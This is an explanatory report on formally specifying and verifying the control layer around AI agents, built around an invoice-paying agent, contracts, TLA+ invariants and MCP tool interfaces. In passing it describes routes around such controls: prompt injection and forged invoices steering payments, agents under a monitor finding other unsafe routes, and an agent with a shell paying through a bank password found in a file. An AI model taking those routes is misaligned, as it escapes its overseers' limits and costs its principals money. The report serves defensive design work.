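# Formal architecture specifications for safety-critical AI systems: what they contain and how they are verified

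## What is a formal architecture specification, and what is it for?

A formal architecture specification describes a computer system in a language with exact rules of meaning. It defines the system's parts, what may pass between them, which states the system may enter and what must be true in every one of those states. Engineers write one so that software tools can search the design for errors, ideally before anyone has built it. Axel van Lamsweerde's *Formal Specification* (2000) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who observed in the late 1940s that annotating programs with statements about their state at chosen points makes them easier to reason about. Floyd, Hoare and Naur turned such annotations into proof methods in the late 1960s.

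In a system that contains an AI, the part suited to formal specification is the control layer, the software or hardware that every action of the AI must pass through before it has an effect. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools) the job of paying its suppliers. The agent may read files and propose payments, but it has no connection to the bank. The control layer receives its proposals and pays out at most 1,000 a day, holds any payment over 50 until a person has approved it, and pays nothing once somebody has given a stop order. These rules don't specify which time zone determines when the day ends, or what happens to a payment that a person approved a second before the stop order.

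### Architecture and its description

The architecture of the invoice system consists of its components and the connections between them. A component is a part that does a definable job and interacts with the others only at known points. The components here are the agent, the control layer, the approval screen and the bank connection. The most important feature of this architecture is that the agent has no direct connection to the bank.

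The international standard *Software, systems and enterprise* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), better known by its number, 42010, defines an architecture more broadly, as the "fundamental concepts or properties of an entity in its environment" plus the principles that govern how people build the entity and let it evolve. An architecture is intangible, so architects express it in a document or model called an architecture description. To conform to the standard, the architect must identify the stakeholders and their concerns, divide the description into views that address those concerns, and record how the views correspond and the reasons for the main decisions. Separate views are useful because one drawing rarely addresses both the finance department's concern with the limit and the security team's concern with the missing line to the bank.

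The standard does not prescribe a notation, method or file format. It suggests some consistency checks but otherwise largely does not address completeness and correctness. A conforming description may therefore consist of boxes, arrows and prose. ISO/IEC/IEEE require more of a "specification", which must identify the expected characteristics of a thing in a "complete, precise and verifiable manner", and boxes and arrows seldom meet that requirement.

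### What "formal" adds

Van Lamsweerde defines "formal" more strictly than people who use it to mean "precise", as they often do. A formal language has a syntax (rules for which sentences are well formed), a semantics (rules for what each sentence means in the domain) and a proof theory (rules for inferring useful information from the specification). Data-flow and state-transition diagrams usually don't meet this definition, because they declare the things of interest without formalising the claims about them.

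A diagram of the invoice system might show three boxes, with one arrow from the agent to the control layer and another from the control layer to the bank. It wouldn't show whether every payment must take that route or only can, or whether the agent may send a new request while an old one is waiting for approval. Two engineers could therefore read it differently and both be right. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes the same problem with ordinary design documents at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Prose, static diagrams and improvised pseudo-code were often ambiguous, or left out details such as what happens when part of the system fails.

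Writing a specification formally is worth the trouble because a formal language has a proof theory, a set of rules for deriving what the specification implies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples in Cedar, an access-rule language that the company uses in a gateway between AI agents and their tools. One rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is gold and the customer's tier is platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule permits nothing; its author meant "or". Another permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, so it applies to every order. In a third example, adding a condition to an exception makes the rule look stricter but permits more, because the exception now blocks fewer requests. An order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked now goes through. An analysis tool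 derives these unstated consequences by turning the rules into formulas and reasoning about all possible requests at once.

The symbols in a formal specification still need an informal interpretation. A formula about a variable called "paid" is useless until someone decides whether money counts as paid when the layer sends the order or when the bank carries it out. Van Lamsweerde points out that this mapping has to stay informal, because a formal definition of it would need its own interpretation, and so on without end. Not every program is worth specifying formally, either. Leslie Lamport (2015), in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, guesses that a couple of prose sentences are enough for 95% of the code that programmers write. Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, puts formal specification at one end of a spectrum, and his main reason for using it is that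 tools can then check the design. A language model can now often comment usefully on a prose design, but it cannot check every case, because the prose does not define what the cases are.

### States, traces and two kinds of property

A state is the value of every variable at one moment. For example, in one state, 940 has been spent today, a payment of 60 is awaiting approval, and there is no stop order. A trace records one run of the system as a sequence of states and events.

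Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. A safety property holds when some bad thing never happens. By their definition, any run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The day's payments never exceed 1,000" is a safety property because once the total reaches 1,001, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property holds when some good thing eventually happens, and by definition every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because, however long the agent has waited, the answer may still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that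 every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The distinction matters for the stop order. "The layer eventually stops" is a liveness property, which a layer satisfies even if it stops months later. "No payment leaves more than one second after the order arrives" is a safety property, because a single late payment, timed by a clock, is enough to show a violation. Safety properties alone don't make a layer useful, since one that refuses every payment never breaks the limit, the approval rule or the stop order.

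Some rules concern the order of events. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a framework for AI agents that call tools, write such rules as formulas over a trace that records each tool call, its arguments and its result. One of their airline rules requires that before every cancellation there is a check, on the same reservation, which confirmed that the customer had not yet flown. In the same style, the approval rule for invoices becomes:

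∀p ∈ Pay: p.amount > 50 ⇒ ∃a ∈ Approve: a ≺ p ∧ a.invoice = p.invoice ∧ a.amount = p.amount

Here a ≺ p means that the approval a came before the payment p. The formula allows two payments of the same invoice to rely on one approval, so a person who approves 400 once may see 800 leave the account. The English rule leaves open whether one approval can cover two payments, and most readers don't notice.

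### Tests, model checks and proofs

A test runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with the expected one. For example, a test of a spending limit might spend 980, request another 30, and check that the system refuses. Even a thousand such tests provide evidence only about those thousand runs.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach and, when a property fails, returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure. For example, a model of the invoice layer might hold the amount spent (0 to 1,000 in whole units), the amount of one pending request (the same range) and two yes-or-no flags, for approval and for the stop order. That makes 1,001 × 1,001 × 2 × 2 combinations, about four million, which a computer can check easily. If the model also allows two requests to be in progress together, the checker can find errors in how they interact.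 With 940 already spent, the layer might check a request for 40 against the limit, then check another request for 40 before recording the first. It would pass both and end the day at 1,020, over the limit. A model checker finds this error because it tries every order of the steps, whereas a test finds it only if the steps happen to run in that order.

Newcombe and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. The engineer responsible for replication in DynamoDB, an AWS database that keeps copies of data in several data centres, had already written informal proofs and tested the code extensively under simulated network faults. He then learned TLA+, wrote a specification in a couple of weeks and ran a model checker on a cluster of ten machines. The checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest trace showing it was 35 steps long,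 and design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed it.

Model checking covers every run of the model, but not of the system built from it. Lamport notes that exhaustive checking is usually possible only for small instances of an abstract specification, though it catches a surprising number of errors even there. A check limited to two simultaneous requests, for example, does not rule out errors that occur only with three.

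A proof does not need that ceiling. To prove that the daily limit holds, one shows that the total starts at 0 and that no permitted step can raise it from 1,000 or less to more than 1,000. The argument then covers any number of requests in any order, but only under its assumptions, for instance that the layer finishes one request before it starts the next and that a restart does not reset the total in the middle of the day. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, a 2025 sequel to the article by Newcombe and colleagues, reports that AWS uses proofs mainly at critical security boundaries. One of these is in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines and has to offer simulated hardware to untrusted guest software. Its developers proved that key properties of this boundary hold whatever the guest does. An AI agent behind a control layer is in much the same position as the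 guest.

### Why specify the control layer and not the AI?

A proof needs a statement of correct behaviour. Somebody can write one for a control layer because the layer is conventional software, with a right response to each request in each state: pay, refuse, or wait for a person. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, whose input may be any email, scanned invoice or conversation history. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, adds that people want agents because they make progress where no human has thought through the cases beforehand, so constraining what an agent can think works against the reason for having it. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, would instead put a deterministic "box" around the agent. If the box limits each refund to the purchase price and each order to one refund, anyone can work out the most that refunds can cost without studying the latest prompt injection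 (instructions planted in text that the agent will read).

The specification still has to represent the AI. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats it as a non-deterministic adversary, a component that may make any available request at any moment. A proof based on this assumption does not depend on the network's internals, so it still holds if the model is replaced.

It also establishes nothing about the agent's judgement. An agent deceived by a forged email can make twenty-five payments of 40 to a swindler in one day without breaking any rule in the example. Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure good work either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports an experiment in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly,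 because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study. A system built by He and colleagues did much better by also giving the agent a plan that a verifier had tried to check against the rules in advance. Across 207 tasks, the system violated none of the formalised rules, and its success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternatives.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether small verifiable components around a larger agent can give meaningful guarantees. Such components can surely guarantee a cap on spending, but they can guarantee that the agent pays the right supplier only if someone can state which suppliers are right.

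### What a useful specification contains

A useful specification of a control layer contains interfaces, states and their transitions, invariants, and testable requirements. A policy document might instead contain only the sentence "the agent stays under human control". Engineers would find it nearly impossible to build a system from that sentence, even though it is hard to object to.

A specification's interfaces list what may pass between components and in what form. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), enforcement depends on a policy language with precise semantics and, typically, a well-defined vocabulary of actions. The sentence about human control defines no such vocabulary, so it might cover only payments, or also an email in which the agent promises a supplier money. In the invoice system, by contrast, the agent can make exactly two requests, to read a file and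 to propose a payment.

The specification also defines the system's states and the transitions, or permitted steps, between them. Designers can write these as a state machine, which describes a system by its variables, starting states and permitted steps. To do so, they must decide whether the agent is under human control when, for instance, the only person who may approve payments is asleep. The layer could, for example, be ready, waiting for approval or stopped, and leave the stopped state only when a person restarts it.

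An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach, such as "today's payments total at most 1,000". "Stays under human control" is not an invariant in this sense, because it names no condition that a tool could evaluate in a given state. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, argues that a reference architecture becomes an executable specification only once its intentions have been turned into enforceable invariants. For example, every action with side effects must go through a policy gateway, so that the model can never call a tool directly. Even a precise invariant can conceal a choice about which past events to count. Rules in Dogwood, a policy language from AWS, can add up past events within a time window, but only those from the current session. If the calling software opens a new session during the day, the sum restarts at zero,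 so the rule limits payments to 1,000 per session rather than per day.

Finally, testable requirements tie the specification to failures an observer could detect. A payment timestamped two seconds after the stop order clearly breaches the one-second rule, but no log entry could show that the agent was no longer "under human control".

Someone has to make all these choices, because a translation program cannot recover decisions that nobody made. Even where the meaning is clear, translation often goes wrong. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. A language model also drafted the formulas for He and colleagues, who then went through the airline's policy by hand, clause by clause, to make sure that every enforceable rule about changes to data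 had at least one formula.

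## What must an interface definition say?

An interface definition should be complete enough for two teams to build the two sides without talking to each other. For AI agents, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists four elements: the actions the agent can take, the form in which it specifies them, the permissions that apply, and how results return to it.

If a control layer has to support a proof, its interface also needs preconditions, which must be true before the layer carries out an action, and a list of errors, since the agent will act on a failure as readily as on a success. It needs timing information as well. *Modeling an Adaptive Cruise Controller in the AADL* (Björnander and Grunske, 2008) describes how components in AADL, an architecture language that began in avionics, have a period, a deadline and a worst-case execution time. The definition must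 also state who may call each action and what each side assumes about the other.

### The invoice agent's interface

A full definition of the invoice agent's two requests might look like this:

| | read_file | propose_payment |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The agent only | The agent only |
| Arguments | *file*: a name from the list of files in the invoice folder | *request*: a new number for each new payment; *invoice*: an invoice number; *account*: a bank account number in valid form; *amount*: a whole number of cents from 1 to 100,000 |
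| Preconditions | The file exists | No stop order is in force; the amount plus today's running total is at most 100,000 cents |
| Effect | None | The layer adds the amount to the running total. It sends payments of up to 5,000 cents to the bank and holds larger ones until a person approves that invoice, account and amount. One approval covers one payment |
| Results | The file's contents | *paid* or *held* |
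| Errors | *malformed*, *no such file* | *malformed*, *stopped*, *over limit*, *expired*, *declined* (by the approver or the bank), *unknown* (the bank has not answered) |
| Timing | Answer within two seconds | Answer within two seconds; held payments expire at midnight UTC; no payment leaves more than one second after a stop order |

The layer assumes nothing about the agent. It does assume that the bank carries out each order at most once and for the stated amount, that approvals come from the people they name, and that the layer's clock is right. The agent may assume that *paid* means the bank has confirmed the payment.

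Several entries settle questions that the English rules left open. A payment approved just before a stop order is either sent within the second or never sent. The running total includes held payments, so two requests for 40 can't both pass when 940 is already spent. The request number prevents double payment when a connection drops. If the agent receives no answer, it repeats the request under the same number and gets the status of the first payment. Without the *unknown* error, which is easy to forget, the layer would have to answer *paid* or *declined* even when the bank's connection failed and the outcome was unclear. A wrong answer would cause the payment to be lost or made twice.

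An agent that receives a refusal may try again. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), the list of actions always includes HALT, which hands control to a person. In the paper's experiments with language models, four refusals in a row trigger it. HALT would be a sensible third action for the invoice agent.

### Contracts and the two checks

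A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The control layer's contract is roughly that if the bank and the clock behave as described, at most 1,000 leaves the account in a day. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2012), in *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, write the general form as

G(H(A) ⇒ P)

where A is the assumption and P the guarantee. H means "at every moment up to now" and G means "at every moment". The component therefore owes its guarantee only for as long as its assumption has never failed.

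The developers of each component verify it against its own contract, by proof or by conventional means. Whoever assembles the system then has two checks to make:

1. Each component's assumptions must follow from the system's own assumptions and the guarantees of the components that supply it.
2. The system's assumptions and all the components' guarantees, taken together, must imply the system's guarantee.

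A system of *n* components needs *n* + 1 proofs, none of which requires examining the inside of a component. This can save a lot of computation. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) reports an analysis of the controller of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to a patient. When the controller was analysed as a single model, the analysis ran for over an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties, whereas the analysis by contracts took 4 minutes 33 seconds.

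The tool behind that result is AGREE, the Assume Guarantee REasoning Environment, which attaches contracts to AADL models and passes the proofs to a model checker. (Engineers can also generate code from AADL models.) Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *AGREE Users Guide*, introduce it with a toy system of three components:

| Component | Input from | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
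| A | the system's input | input < 20 | output < 2 × input |
| B | A | input < 20 | output < input + 15 |
| C | A and B | none | output = sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | outside | input < 10 | output < 50 |

Suppose first that every signal is an integer. The system's input is at most 9, so A's input is below 20 as required. A's output is below 18, so at most 17, which satisfies B's assumption. B's output is below 32, so at most 31. C adds the two outputs, so its result is at most 48. Both checks succeed.

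If the signals are real numbers, the input can be 9.9. A's output can then approach 19.8 and B's can approach 34.8, so their total can exceed 54. Every component's assumption still holds, since A's output stays below 20, but the second check fails. AGREE's counterexample has an input of 9.5 and an output of exactly 50. The guide suggests restricting the input to less than 8 and leaves the exact limit as an exercise. C's output is always below 4 × input + 15, so any input up to and including 8.75 is safe.

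The two systems differ only in data type. The integer version is safe only because each strict inequality implicitly removes a whole unit. An interface definition that gives an argument's type only as "number" omits the fact that determines whether this system is safe, which is one reason the invoice interface counts whole cents.

### Circular assumptions

The first check can go wrong when components supply each other's inputs. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) warns of this with an example in which two components feed each other, and each assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. Each guarantee seems to justify the other component's assumption, so a careless proof succeeds. But if both components merely copy their input to their output, the value −5 can circulate forever without either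 component breaking its contract, because neither assumption ever held.

AGREE avoids the mistake by induction over time. It puts the components in an order, which the user sometimes has to choose. To establish the first component's assumption at step *t*, the proof may use the second's guarantee only up to step *t* − 1. The second component's assumption at step *t* may then rest on what the first guarantees at step *t*, so no statement supports itself. At the first step there is no earlier guarantee, so the first component's assumption has to follow from the system's assumptions alone. In the copying loop, nothing shows that the first value is positive, so the proof correctly fails. If the loop starts at 1 and passes each value on one step later, the proof succeeds.

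The invoice layer contains a loop like this. Its limit check assumes that the running total is correct, while the ledger that keeps the total assumes that the limit check never passes a payment that would exceed the limit. The total correctly starts the day at 0. After that, each limit check relies on the total left by the previous payment, and the ledger relies on the current check. The two payments that took the day's spending to 1,020 in the earlier example violated this order, because the second check used a total that did not yet include the first.

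### A flight control system with four computers

The toy example shows how the method works, but not whether it is useful for requirements that somebody else wrote. Backes and colleagues, from the avionics firm Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, tried it on a flight control system that NASA had designed for a simulated transport aircraft. The system has four flight control computers that check one another, and each sends its own signal to every actuator (a device that moves a control surface). Other researchers had already written a hierarchy of requirements in English for the system, of the kind needed to certify an aircraft.

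The team wrote contracts for the whole system (2 guarantees), each flight control computer (9) and the three parts inside each computer, which select the sensor readings (11), compute the control laws (1) and select the output signals (9). On a laptop, AGREE proved the system's contract from those of the four computers in 7 seconds, and the computer's contract from those of its parts in 115 seconds.

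The top-level guarantees are narrower than the English requirements they represent. The researchers found one requirement, that the system "shall detect and mitigate" faults, too vague to formalise. Two others required a certain handling grade after failures, which is subjective because it rates how easily a pilot can fly the aircraft. The team replaced these requirements with two precise properties. The average of the four signals to any actuator stays within fixed bounds however many units fail, and the number of valid signals never rises. (In the paper's English wording, the number of *failed* components decreases, which is the reverse of the formula the tool checked.) The first property holds because a failed computer's signal drops to zero and the others scale theirs up. With one failure, three signals multiplied by 4/3 have the same total as four ordinary ones. An aircraft needs bounded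 signals to handle well, but they don't guarantee good handling.

The work exposed faults in the requirements at three stages, and the paper gives an example from each:

- **While writing the formulas.** A table for combining four redundant readings covered the case where their spread was less than a tolerance and the case where it was greater. If the spread exactly equalled the tolerance, the selected value could be anything.
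- **While checking a design against its requirements.** When two redundant sensors disagreed, a requirement called for an equivalent value from the satellite and inertial navigation unit. If one of the sensors agreed with that unit, the design instead averaged the two. Domain experts decided that the design was right and the requirement wrong.
- **While checking whether anyone could build the component.** One requirement set a multiplier to 0 when an actuator command had failed, and another set it to 1 when the local data link had failed. If both failed, no component could comply. The engineers who drafted the requirements and the ones who formalised them had all missed this. They resolved it by giving the first rule precedence.

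The third check, realisability, is stricter than checking for contradictions in a contract. For example, a contract might require a component to accept any integer and output exactly half of it, as an integer. This contract is consistent because an input of 2 allows an output of 1, but nobody can build the component because an input of 3 has no valid output.

Backes and colleagues also report that the team started without descriptions of the component interfaces and, once it received them, found that many of its formulas were wrong. When a design failed its requirement, the team often changed the requirement. Each change may well have been correct, as the experts judged in the sensor case, but a team that did this routinely would end up proving only that the design meets requirements rewritten to fit it.

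The AGREE result depends on the assumption that all the components run on one clock, which the system's designers considered reasonable. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues warn that their version of the analysis can miss errors in systems without a common clock. People approve invoices at irregular times, so the invoice system would need a model that allows for this.

### A short list of actions or a shell

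A flight computer exchanges a fixed set of signals, but the designer of an AI agent has to decide how many actions to offer and how much each can do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a finite list of action types, a type for each parameter, and a deterministic function that takes the action, its parameters and the context and returns "allow" or "deny". The model proposes an action, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter carries it out. If the checker is correct and nothing can bypass it, no model output can trigger an action that is off the list or denied.

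The proof that the invoice agent can't exceed the limit is short because there are only two actions to check, and one of them, reading a file, spends nothing. Suppose both were replaced by a single action, *run_command*, whose argument is any line of text for a command shell. The list would be shorter, but the checker would have to work out what an arbitrary program will do before it runs, which no algorithm can do for all programs. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that one shell command can load scripts, start other programs and perform many file and network operations. If the agent had network access and found a bank password in a file, it could pay a supplier without calling *propose_payment*. Any remaining guarantees would have to come from restrictions enforced outside the shell.

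Flowsh, a shell built by Kim and colleagues, tracks which secret or untrusted data a command has read, keeps file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave. It does this without trying to predict a command's effects. On everyday office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer human approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox, but agents completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. None of the researchers' prompt-injection attacks succeeded. Flowsh's guarantees cover where data flows and which actions untrusted data can influence. They can't include a rule such as "one approval covers one payment", because Flowsh doesn't represent payments.

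*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that narrow interfaces make rules easier to state. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, but 5 of the 25 for agents with a fixed job did. They also judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in three benchmarks for specialised agents (an airline and retail assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant). All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The remaining requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. The medical figures deserve less weight because a language model wrote those rules for the study.

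The range of values each argument accepts also matters. The invoice agent may name any valid account, so a forged email can still direct its payments to a swindler. If the *account* argument were instead a choice from a supplier list that only the finance department can edit, the type check would block that attack unless the swindler had got onto the list. However, a genuine new supplier would have to wait to be added. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a typed call can be valid and still wrong. For example, paying the right supplier for goods that never arrived satisfies every type in the table.

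Action lists tend to grow after launch, so the definition should also cover how they change. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a system that uses a solver to compare each new policy with the old one. Changes that only narrow the agent's powers take effect automatically, while changes that widen them need separate approval.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to them. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives each tool a name, a description, a schema for its arguments and, optionally, a schema for its results. It also separates malformed requests from execution errors, such as a tool rejecting a date in the past, because a model can often correct execution errors and try again.

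This covers the arguments, results and errors in the invoice table. However, a tool definition has no field for preconditions, and its schema can be as broad as its author likes. One example tool in the specification accepts any database query as a string. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but the requirement doesn't ensure that they do. The previous revision, from Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

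Tools can also carry annotations, for instance that a tool only reads data. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses that annotations are hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It suggests asking of every proposed annotation, "Is it a hint or a contract?" If an annotation's value depends on its being true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. In this report's terms, MCP supplies the syntax of an interface, and the control layer has to supply the contract. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also lists gaps that need closing before MCP can be used with confidence where security is critical.

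### Contracts with probabilities

All the contracts so far are absolute. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that a whole system built on a language model can't have an absolute contract, because the same instruction may produce different plans on different runs, and sensors are noisy and capture only part of the world. At best, such a system can have a contract that holds with a stated probability.

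They also argue that such a system needs three separate layers, because the facts that bear on safety arrive at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home. Software can check its plan against the rules before it moves. Only sensor data can show that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and the force of the robot's arm is measurable only while the arm is moving. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next one's assumption. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

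Pr(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

whatever the relation between their failures. The exact value is p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁₂, where p₂|₁ is the probability that the second layer succeeds given that the first has, and p₃|₁₂ the probability that the third does given both.

If each of three layers works with probability 0.9 and the system is safe only when all three work, the system is safe with probability 0.7 if no two layers ever fail together, 0.729 if they fail independently and 0.9 if they always fail together. Calculating the actual probability requires the conditional probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones, so the standard statistical bounds for independent samples do not apply, and changing the model means measuring everything again.

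When every layer must succeed, a shared weakness makes an estimate that assumes independence too pessimistic, which is an error on the safe side. When components are redundant, and one is supposed to catch what the other misses, the same assumption makes the estimate too optimistic, which is dangerous. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. If two such agents each fail on 10% of missions, independence would predict that both fail on 1%, but the measured overlap implies about 9.5%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no significant further reduction.

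Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that the obvious fixes work poorly. If one assumes nothing about how failures coincide, four components that each work 75% of the time have a guaranteed joint reliability of zero. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be worse, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. Their own method measures how often stages succeed together and computes the worst case consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage pipeline, additional measurements of this kind raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%, which is still too low for a system that pays invoices.

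Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where they are achievable, as they are for the control layer and for a neural network whose outputs a simple monitor can override. The invoice layer's daily limit needs no probability for the agent's behaviour, because its contract assumes nothing about the agent. A promise such as "the agent proposes payments only for genuine invoices" does need one. Even then, a 99% success rate on ordinary mail is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a swindler, who can keep rewording a forged invoice until one version works.

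## How do state machines and invariants rule out unsafe behaviour?

The invoice layer's contract guarantees that at most 1,000 leaves the account in a day, whatever the agent does. To prove this, engineers need an exact description of every step the layer can take, which they usually write as a state machine. Its initial condition specifies the possible starting states, and its next-step relation is a formula that is true of two states when the system can go from the first to the second in one step.

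Lamport's language TLA+ describes whole systems this way. Huang, Topcu and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, use it for a drone and the computer model that tracks the drone's condition. Their specification has the form

I ∧ N ∧ F

where ∧ means "and", I is the initial condition, N is the next-step relation and F lists fairness assumptions, which determine the steps that must eventually happen. The daily limit depends only on I and N.

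### The invoice layer in six actions

A small model of the invoice layer needs three variables. *Mode* is Running, Awaiting approval or Halted, *spent* is the money paid out today, and *reserved* is the amount of the payment waiting for approval, or 0 if there is none. The model covers one day, allows one waiting payment at a time and counts whole units rather than cents. Its initial condition is

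Init: mode = Running ∧ spent = 0 ∧ reserved = 0

and its next-step relation, Next, permits any of these actions. A prime marks a variable's value after the step.

| Action | Condition before the step | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay *a* (1 to 50) | mode ≠ Halted; spent + a ≤ 1,000 | spent′ = spent + a |
| Hold *a* (51 to 1,000) | mode = Running; spent + a ≤ 1,000 | reserved′ = a; mode′ = Awaiting approval |
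| Approve | mode = Awaiting approval | spent′ = spent + reserved; reserved′ = 0; mode′ = Running |
| Decline | mode = Awaiting approval | reserved′ = 0; mode′ = Running |
| Stop | mode ≠ Halted | reserved′ = 0; mode′ = Halted |
| Restart | mode = Halted | mode′ = Running |

TLA+ also requires the author to list the variables that an action leaves alone. In full, the first row is

Pay(a): mode ≠ Halted ∧ spent + a ≤ 1000 ∧ spent′ = spent + a ∧ mode′ = mode ∧ reserved′ = reserved

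The agent has no variables of its own and appears only as a free choice of when to propose a payment and for how much. Approve and Decline are separate actions because only a person may take them. In *Concordat* (2026), a system of typed protocols for language-model agents, the model can likewise request a human decision, but only an approver function supplied by the application can make it.

### A fault in which every check passes

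This first version records the waiting amount but leaves it out of the limit check. Suppose the layer has already spent 900:

| Step | Limit check | Mode | Spent | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | | Running | 900 | 0 |
| Hold 80 | 900 + 80 = 980, passes | Awaiting approval | 900 | 80 |
| Pay 40 | 900 + 40 = 940, passes | Awaiting approval | 940 | 80 |
| Approve | none | Running | 1,020 | 0 |

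This fault can occur without overlapping steps, unlike the earlier race between two requests for 40. Each check is correct when it runs, but Approve then relies on a check that is out of date because 40 has since left the account.

The fix is to reserve the money when the agent proposes the payment. In the table of actions, the condition for both Pay and Hold becomes spent + reserved + a ≤ 1,000. With 900 spent and 80 reserved, the layer now rejects the payment of 40 but would still allow a payment of 20.

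Another option is to leave Pay and Hold unchanged and repeat the limit check at approval. The total would then stay within the limit, but the layer could refuse an invoice that a person had just approved. Reservation avoids that problem, but an agent that proposes a payment of 1,000 first thing in the morning blocks all other payments until somebody declines it or it expires. The interface defined earlier has this drawback because it counts held payments towards the running total.

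Faults of this kind occur in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents overran a budget, drawn from public reports on 21 software projects. Khan went looking for overruns, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are. Eleven of the incidents involved parallel sub-agents spending from the same budget. When Khan reproduced that pattern with a shared counter and no lock, spending exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, and with a properly locked counter in none of 30. Reservations are harder when nobody knows the price in advance. An invoice states its amount, but for calls to language models, Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost.

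A payment design from the same year has a similar gap. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) checks each request against a daily budget of 100, but counts only payments that have settled or whose access token the agent has already used. It leaves out a payment whose settlement has begun but not finished. Settlement runs as a database transaction, but the paper lists the budget check as a separate, earlier step, so two simultaneous requests might both pass it. Checking a formal model would show within seconds whether they can, but the paper puts formal verification out of scope.

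The check must also cover the total across all agents. In an example from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), agents share a budget of $100,000 but each sees only its own state, so together they can overspend even if each acts sensibly. The proposed remedy resembles the invoice layer: agents propose actions, and a component with access to the global state decides.

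### Why "spent is at most 1,000" is not enough for a proof

In the repaired machine, *spent* never exceeds 1,000. Since a day may contain any number of steps, the proof uses induction. Write Inv for the claimed invariant and Inv′ for the same statement about the values after a step. The two obligations are

Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

Inv is true at the start, and any permitted step from a state where Inv is true leads to another state where it is true. Inv is therefore true in every reachable state, however long the system runs.

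If Inv is spent ≤ 1,000, it is true at the start, but the second obligation fails. A state with 950 spent and 80 reserved satisfies Inv, and Approve then raises the amount spent to 1,030. The repaired machine can never reach that state, because the new limit check would have refused the payment that led to it, but the obligation applies to every state that satisfies Inv, reachable or not. So spent ≤ 1,000 is an invariant of the repaired machine, but not an inductive one.

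The state with 950 and 80 suggests what to add, which is a relation between the two amounts:

Inv: reserved ≥ 0 ∧ spent + reserved ≤ 1000

At the start the sum is 0. The proof then considers each action in turn:

- **Pay** raises the sum by *a*, and its condition has already checked that the new sum is at most 1,000.
- **Hold** makes the sum spent + a, which the same condition keeps within the limit.
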